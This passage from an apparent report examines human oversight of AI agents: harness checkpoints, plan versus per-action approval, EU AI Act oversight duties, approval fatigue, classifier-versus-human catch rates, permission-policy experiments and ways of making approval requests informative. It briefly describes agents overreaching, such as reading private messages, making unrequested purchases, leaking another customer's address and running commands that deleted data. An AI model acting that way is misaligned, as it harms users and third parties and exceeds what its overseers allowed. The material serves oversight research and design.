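| Every match | 4.2 | 30.1 | 54.9 |
| Every match, with the street partly hidden | 0.9 | 7.6 | 64.5 |
| Street check | 0 | 0 | 66.5 |

Listing every match reduced the wrong changes but let agents read and repeat the other customer's details. When the house number was hidden, agents often leaked the other customer's street name instead, by reading both street names aloud and asking the user to choose. This happened in nearly two thirds of the relevant conversations, and the table's figures for revealed data do not include it.

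The street check requires the user's street and returns an account only if it matches. Agents completed 66.5% of tasks with it, compared with 66.0% when no second customer existed. The two zeros follow from the design, provided the user gives the true address. Anyone who knows the street can pass the check, so a company would still need a separate way to authenticate customers.

Such collisions may be uncommon with deployed tools. Three of the four lookups that clearly returned only the first match came from benchmarks. About two in five of the sampled tools that limit their results don't indicate that more records exist. But nearly all of them return at least ten records, which would include both customers here.

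The standard and the cost rule can conflict. Suppose one request in 1,000 involves a hidden second customer, and a wrong change costs $500. Asking a reviewer who catches 90% of errors saves 45 cents on average but costs $2. Under the cost rule the agent wouldn't ask, but the standard still requires it to look or ask. Looking is usually much cheaper than asking, so the conflict matters mainly when no lookup can settle the question. The standard also protects the second customer, whose loss a company may leave out when it estimates $L$.

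### How a checkpoint works

A checkpoint in the harness holds even if the model has lost the user's instruction to wait, as apparently happened with Summer Yue's inbox. It works in five steps:

1. The harness intercepts the tool call and pauses before running it.
2. It saves the agent's context and its position in the task.
3. It shows a person the proposed action and its likely effects.
4. The person approves the action, edits it or rejects it.
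5. The harness restores the saved state, carries out the decision and gives the model the result.

LangChain, which develops the agent framework LangGraph, calls such a pause an interrupt. LangGraph saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely for an answer, so the reviewer can respond the next day and no program has to keep running in the meantime. A harness that treated silence as approval would let the agent proceed unchecked while the reviewer was away.

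The reviewer can catch only errors that the request makes visible. The table shows two requests for the same deletion.

| Information | Poor request | Better request |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Delete old backup | Permanently delete `/backups/archive` |
| Effect | Frees disk space | Removes 180 GB of files dated 2023 |
| Recovery | Not stated | No other copy found |
| Assumption | Not stated | The nightly backups cover the same data; the agent has not checked |
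| Alternative | Not stated | Move the archive to slower storage, which frees the same space |

An ordinary program should fill in as much of the approval request as possible, because the agent's own summary may repeat its mistake. If the person edits the action, the new version should pass the same automatic checks as the original. The harness should also confirm that the files have not changed since the person saw the list of them.

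Resuming an agent after a pause can repeat actions it has already taken. LangGraph divides a task into units of code called nodes, and when a person responds to an interrupt, the node containing it restarts from the beginning. If a node emails the team about a planned deletion and then asks for approval, it would send the email again after the person approves.

To avoid this, a developer can place the interrupt before the email or put the two in separate nodes. LangChain recommends putting actions with outside effects in separately recorded tasks and making workflows idempotent (safe to repeat). For example, a payment service can use a unique order number to recognise a repeated request and charge the customer only once. The harness must also resume with the same thread ID, the label that identifies the saved run.

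### Approving a plan or each action

A person can approve the agent's plan before it starts or review individual actions as they come up.

| | Approval of a plan | Approval of each action |
|---|---|---|
| What the person sees | The goal, the order of steps and what the agent intends to leave alone | The exact command and its target |
| Errors it can catch | A misunderstood request or a missing step | A wrong folder, amount or recipient |
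| Errors it can miss | Problems that appear only during the work | A series of reasonable actions that serves the wrong goal |
| Cost of a 50-step run at $2 per question | $2 | $100 |

Approving an agent's plan in advance cannot cover problems the agent has yet to discover. In 97 of AgentAbstain's 263 pairs (37%), a reason to stop appeared only after the agent had begun using its tools. Liu and colleagues chose that share when they built the test, so it does not show how often such problems arise in ordinary work. The problems include failed tools and conflicting records, which no plan can fully anticipate.

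The law firm Bristows warns that reviewing every action creates a bottleneck and that busy teams end up approving actions without properly checking them. The cost in the table doesn't include this problem. A reviewer who sees only one command may also lack the context to judge it.

The two methods work better together. A person can approve the plan, and the harness can then pause only for irreversible actions and departures from it. If the 50-step run contains three such actions, the agent asks four questions, including the request to approve the plan, at a total cost of $8.

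A program can detect a departure from a plan only if the plan is specific. An attempt to delete the archive would have triggered a pause if the administrator had approved "delete nightly backups more than 30 days old", but not if the approved plan had been "delete old backups". Neither CASEL nor AgentAbstain tests departures from a plan as a trigger, so the case for this trigger rests more on reasoning than on measurements.

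### What EU law requires

For some uses of AI, human oversight will become a legal duty in the European Union. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the relevant text of the EU's AI Act, which applies to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

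- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The article requires oversight that matches the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but a person need not approve every action. For an irreversible action, such as sending an email, the power to override is useful only if the person can use it before the agent acts. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Exceptions are possible for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

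According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep any of the system's automatic logs that they control for at least six months.

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the general definitions cover them and the high-risk rules apply only to agents that qualify as high-risk systems. An agent that selects job applicants probably would qualify, but one that clears disk space on an ordinary company server probably would not. A company cannot avoid the high-risk classification by adding a human reviewer. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a condition of compliance, not an exemption.

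These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives two new dates:

| High-risk systems | Examples | Date the rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | Employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
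| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | Medical devices, machinery | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review, which gives these examples, notes that the Annex III rules would otherwise have applied from 2 August 2026. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, so an organisation that wants to know whether its oversight works will have to measure what share its own reviewers catch.

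## Do people catch the errors they are asked to review?

A human checkpoint prevents harm only if the reviewer notices that something is wrong. Suppose the agent on the full server has asked the administrator for permission 60 times in one afternoon, mostly to list files or move old logs, and now asks to delete the archive. The administrator may approve the deletion out of habit, even if the request includes a clear warning that no other copy exists.

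### Why reviewers miss errors

Approval fatigue is the decline in people's attention when they have to approve many actions. Clinics have a similar problem with software that warns staff about drugs and reminds them of recommended care. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined two possible causes. Staff may have too much complex work to consider each alert, or they may become desensitised by seeing the same alert repeatedly. A lighter workload would help with overload, but even a rested reviewer can stop noticing requests that keep looking the same.

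Automation bias can affect even the first request a person reviews, because people tend to approve a proposal that looks competent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also describe a slower effect. As a system does more of the work, the people overseeing it lose the skills and knowledge they need when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge called this an irony of automation in 1983.

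Errors are especially hard to catch in work that looks correct. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, code that visibly failed, or code that passed the available checks but had a silent defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not reveal the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

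### What an approval rate can show

Users approve 97% of the permission requests in Claude Code, according to Anthropic, which suggests that many of them click through without reading. But an attentive reviewer would also approve most requests, because most are harmless. Let $h$ be the share of requests that are harmful, $c$ the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and $f$ the share of harmless ones that the reviewer refuses. The approval rate is then

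$$A = (1-h)(1-f) + h(1-c)$$

Suppose 1% of requests are harmful. A reviewer who refuses all of these and 2% of the harmless ones approves 97% of requests. A reviewer who refuses 3% of requests at random also approves 97% of requests, including 97% of the harmful ones.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. However, people may reject an error-free plan because they prefer another approach, so the two rates don't show that users review plans more carefully.

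A rising approval rate is ambiguous too. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code changes to open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of their reviews. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers were not simply becoming more lenient.

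The researchers consider habituation the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had good reason to trust the agents more would still have inspected the code just as closely as before. But better code also needs fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the study. Without a separate measure of code quality, it is impossible to tell from the data whether the reviewers became less careful or the agents improved.

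Many people admit that they do not read every request. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed software practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could give more than one answer, and 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they pay more attention to requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, which is sensible but fails when a dangerous command looks routine.

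### Anthropic's comparison of people and a classifier

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers catch by giving them requests known to be harmful. Anthropic published such a test on 7 August 2026 to support its decision to make auto mode the default in Claude Code. Auto mode's classifier replaces most human approvals, so the company had to show that the change was safe.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured, and they worked in a prepared environment instead of on their own projects. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, whether or not the tester approved it.

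People stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, so readers can calculate how many commands both stopped and how many neither did.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person stopped | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

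People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change. Approval fatigue could explain why people caught fewer later on, but so could differences between testers, since those who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

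A catch rate this low makes asking for review much less useful. In the earlier example of the cost rule, a reviewer who catches 90% of errors is worth asking once the possible loss exceeds about $111. At a catch rate of 13.6%, that threshold rises to about $735.

The testers may have been less careful than developers working on their own code, since they had nothing to lose if a command damaged the environment. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which made them easier for the classifier to catch. The classifier did far worse in the independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests, where *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a miss rate of 81.0%. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for its own comparison, but the classifier probably wasn't blocking almost everything, because Anthropic had earlier measured a low false-alarm rate on employees' work.

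Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model classified 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval as containing a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, versus 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This comparison may be unfair to manual approval, because users choose the mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer stories from Anthropic, describes an engineer who switches out of auto mode to check each call by hand when working on live infrastructure. If many users do this, sessions with manual approval will involve riskier work.

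Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result, since fewer interruptions make Claude Code more useful. But even if the test exaggerates the classifier's advantage, the human testers still approved more than six out of seven commands that Anthropic considered clearly dangerous.

### An experiment with three ways of giving permission

People did considerably better in a preregistered experiment from the same month, meaning that the researcher recorded the analysis plan before collecting the data. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) analyzed data from 113 people who did not work in the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and errands.

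The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Each participant used one of three permission designs:

- **Approval of each action:** the participant allowed or refused all 18 actions.
- **Automatic screening:** a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones.
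- **User-written rules:** before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| Permission design | Participants | Requests per person | Overreaching actions approved when shown | Overreaching actions blocked in total |
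|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 142 of 238 (60%) |
| Automatic screening | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 166 of 308 (54%) |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 97 of 245 (40%) |

The last two columns of the table differ for user-written rules because some actions never reached the participant. "Never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions automatically, and "allow" rules let 15 through. After adjusting for the actions and their order, Yan found that user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action, and 14.5 points less than automatic screening. Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

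The rules gave little protection because participants rarely used them to decide in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved most of the overreaching actions. Only 10 of 35 participants chose "never" for private information, although every action that involved it was overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked all of these without interfering with the tasks.

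It is less clear why this group approved so much. People who chose "never" did not see those requests, so those who did may have been more permissive. But this cannot explain the whole difference, because 60% of all overreaching actions went through in this group, compared with 40% when participants approved each action. Having written rules may have made people feel protected, but the experiment did not test this. Participants in all three groups reported a lot of control, so their sense of control was a poor guide to how much overreach they blocked.

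Assignment to groups was not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the user-written rules group. The first 94 participants, whom Yan assigned at random, showed a similar pattern.

### Why people did better in the second test

When asked to approve each action, people blocked 60% of the overreach, compared with 13.6% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. Approval fatigue cannot explain most of this gap, because Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. The studies also differed in several other ways.

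| | Anthropic's test | Yan's experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Main job | Coding, with permission requests along the way | Supervising the assistant |
| Requests that the person should question | One per session | Seven of 18 |
| What the request showed | A command | A description in plain language |
| Preparation | No information about what the study measured | Eight questions about similar actions, and an instruction to answer carefully |
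| Number of requests | More than 50 in some sessions | 10 to 18 on average |

The preparation may have helped a great deal. Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants whether an assistant should buy an optional travel extra or read private messages without being told to. The same kinds of action then appeared in the test. Overreach was also so common that it kept reminding participants to stay alert.

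The two tests also measured different judgments. Nobody should approve a clearly destructive command, but a traveller might reasonably accept the assistant's suggestion of $12 travel insurance. When participants were asked to approve each action, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, while 21% allowed a public post about their trip. Some participants probably wanted the actions they approved, so the 40.3% approval rate is not purely an error rate.

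No experiment has varied these conditions separately. Everyday use resembles Anthropic's test in that harmful requests are rare and arrive while the user is busy with other work. It resembles Yan's experiment when a person's only job is to review what the agent proposes.

### How asking more often can reduce safety

If each request makes the reviewer less attentive to the next, asking about more actions can let more harm through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explores this with a simulation of a reviewer who becomes tired. The model assumes that a reviewer catches a dangerous action with probability

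$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of requests so far and $C$ is the reviewer's capacity. The reviewer catches everything up to that capacity. Each further request lowers the probability by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, ten of them dangerous, and the reviewer can handle 25 requests. A program chooses which actions to ask about, starting with those that look most suspicious. In the table, the number of dangerous actions in each set of requests is invented, and those actions are assumed to be spread evenly through the set.

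| Requests to the reviewer | Dangerous actions among them | Average chance of catching one | Caught | Let through, out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 100% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 8 | 99% | 7.9 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10 | 56% | 5.6 | 4.4 |

Asking the reviewer about 30 of the 100 actions lets through fewer than half as many dangerous actions as asking about all 100, because many of the dangerous ones then arrive when the reviewer is barely paying attention. If the reviewer is asked about only ten, most of the dangerous actions never reach them.

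This advantage depends on the program choosing well. If it picked the 30 actions at random, about three would be dangerous, so about seven dangerous actions would go through and asking about everything would be safer. In this model, extra requests do harm only when they take attention away from more suspicious actions.

The order of requests matters for the same reason. If all 100 actions could wait and the reviewer looked at the 30 most suspicious first, only about 1.3 dangerous actions would get through. This could work for a batch of proposed deletions, but an agent often needs an answer before it can take the next step.

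Turan ran the simulation on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many difficult cases. For a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Sending every action for review let 57% through. With twice the capacity, the best policy sent 72% for review and let 22% of the dangerous ones through.

These results come from a simulation, and Turan did not measure how human reviewers tire. The curve's shape follows from the assumption that attention falls with every request beyond a certain number and never recovers, even after a break. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, while Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands from the beginning. The model shows how more oversight could backfire, but a team cannot use its numbers to decide how many requests to send.

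### Fewer requests

The simulation and the decline in Anthropic's test both suggest that agents should ask for approval less often, but doing so did not improve review in Yan's experiment. Automatic screening cut the requests from 18 to 10, yet participants approved slightly more of the overreaching actions they saw. Eighteen requests may be too few to cause fatigue, so asking less often could still help in longer sessions.

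Many users already limit permission requests in a less careful way. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks off. For these users, a classifier replaces very little human review.

Removing an approval request makes sense when something else protects against the mistake, such as a tested way to undo it. Some users keep human review for actions that affect other people. One engineer in Vorwerck's account uses auto mode for coding but reviews the agent's comments on colleagues' work before it sends them, and a manager at another company does not let auto mode approve emails or chat messages.

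### Showing effects instead of commands

A reviewer who reads every request may still lack the information to judge it. Zhong and colleagues found that uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the 290 reported cases of file misuse. For instance, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains to run.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an approver decides better after seeing what a command does. Its system, Caper, first runs the command in a sandbox without network access. It records which files changed, whether the command read any secrets and whether it tried to connect to another computer. The approver then keeps the result or restores the earlier state.

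In one task, the user asked the agent to update a database with the command `make migrate`. The command also deleted three tables, which nobody could tell from its name. Caper's report showed that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the part of the program that did the update.

The researchers used 102 tasks in which an ordinary command ran a harmful tool, and paired each with a harmless task that had the same request and command.

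| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm (%) | Harmless tasks blocked (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6 | 61.8 |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9 | 61.8 |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8 | 1.0 |

Without seeing the commands' effects, the approver could prevent harm only by also blocking most harmless tasks. Predicted effects helped it prevent more harm, but it remained just as suspicious of harmless commands. It could tell harmful commands from harmless ones only when given the observed effects.

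The result shows that the command often lacks the information any reviewer would need. The approver in this study was a language model, so people may not improve as much. The method also cannot preview changes to outside systems, because the sandbox blocks them.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed a display that listed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The 12 people who tested the display found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

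With only 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Still, a request that lists the agent's assumptions, like the better request in the disk example, may save reviewers time without helping them catch more errors. The participants also judged answers to questions after the agent had finished, which is a different task from deciding whether to allow a deletion.

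### Reviewing plans

Users reject plans more often, which suggests that they are willing to change plans, but a good plan can make people trust the work that follows too much. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do.

In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 12 people used an agent that let them edit its plan, take over its web browser and approve important actions. Even with these controls, 16 of the 31 attempts that ended without running out of time or hitting a technical fault produced a wrong result. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts at it were wrong.

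A later study compared three displays and found that people caught the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often gave the reason that the agent had followed a reasonable process. Approving a sensible plan therefore does not replace checking the individual steps.

### Planted test errors

An organisation can measure its reviewers' catch rate by occasionally inserting a request it knows is wrong. Mitchell and colleagues call these requests canaries. If a reviewer misses several, the organisation can give that person a break, different work or more training. The planted request must have no effect if the reviewer approves it, as in Anthropic's test.

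A reliable estimate of reviewers' catch rate takes a fair number of planted errors. If reviewers catch 25 of 50, the measured rate is 50%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Planting errors more often gives an estimate sooner, but it can make reviewers unusually alert, so the measured rate may be higher than the rate for real errors. The planted errors should also resemble the real ones, because a reviewer who notices a command to erase a whole disk may still approve the deletion of the wrong customer's archive.

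Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance. If managers use the results to rate employees, reviewers may learn to look for the tests and refuse anything unusual, so the organisation should also record how many correct actions its reviewers refuse.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) argues that companies should measure how many problems people finally detect, after allowing for gaps in automatic monitoring and mistakes by monitors and reviewers. Suppose monitoring covers 90% of an agent's actions and flags 80% of the problems in the actions it covers, and reviewers recognise 70% of the flagged problems. The company then catches $0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.7$, or about 50%, of the problems, even though none of the three rates looks especially low.

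This matters because less than 0.01% of AI agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review, according to the same paper. Better reviewers cannot catch problems that the monitoring does not flag for review.

### Separate reviewers

The person who started an agent usually wants it to finish, so they have a reason to approve its requests. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving the review to someone who does not benefit from approval and who knows the work well enough to judge it. They also suggest rotating reviewers between tasks and having a second person check the most serious actions. They base these recommendations on research into other kinds of automation and do not test them on agents.

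If two people each catch a share $c$ of errors independently, together they catch

$$1 - (1-c)^2$$

Two reviewers would catch about 25% of errors at the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's test, and 84% if each caught 60% alone. A second reviewer is therefore more useful after the organisation has improved the conditions for the first.

Even these figures are too high if both reviewers tend to miss the same errors. In Anthropic's test, people stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both the classifier and a person would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second reviewer needs different information, such as the observed effects of the command or direct knowledge of the files, to catch what the first missed.

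Reviewers may also disagree because they accept different levels of risk. Turan had a language model label the 125 test actions in the role of several kinds of reviewer. It labelled 45 of them safe as a "cautious" reviewer and 87 as a "pragmatic" one. Human reviewers may differ less, but an organisation that wants consistent decisions should agree on what reviewers may approve before requests arrive. For example, it could forbid anyone to approve a permanent deletion until someone has confirmed that another copy exists and can be restored.
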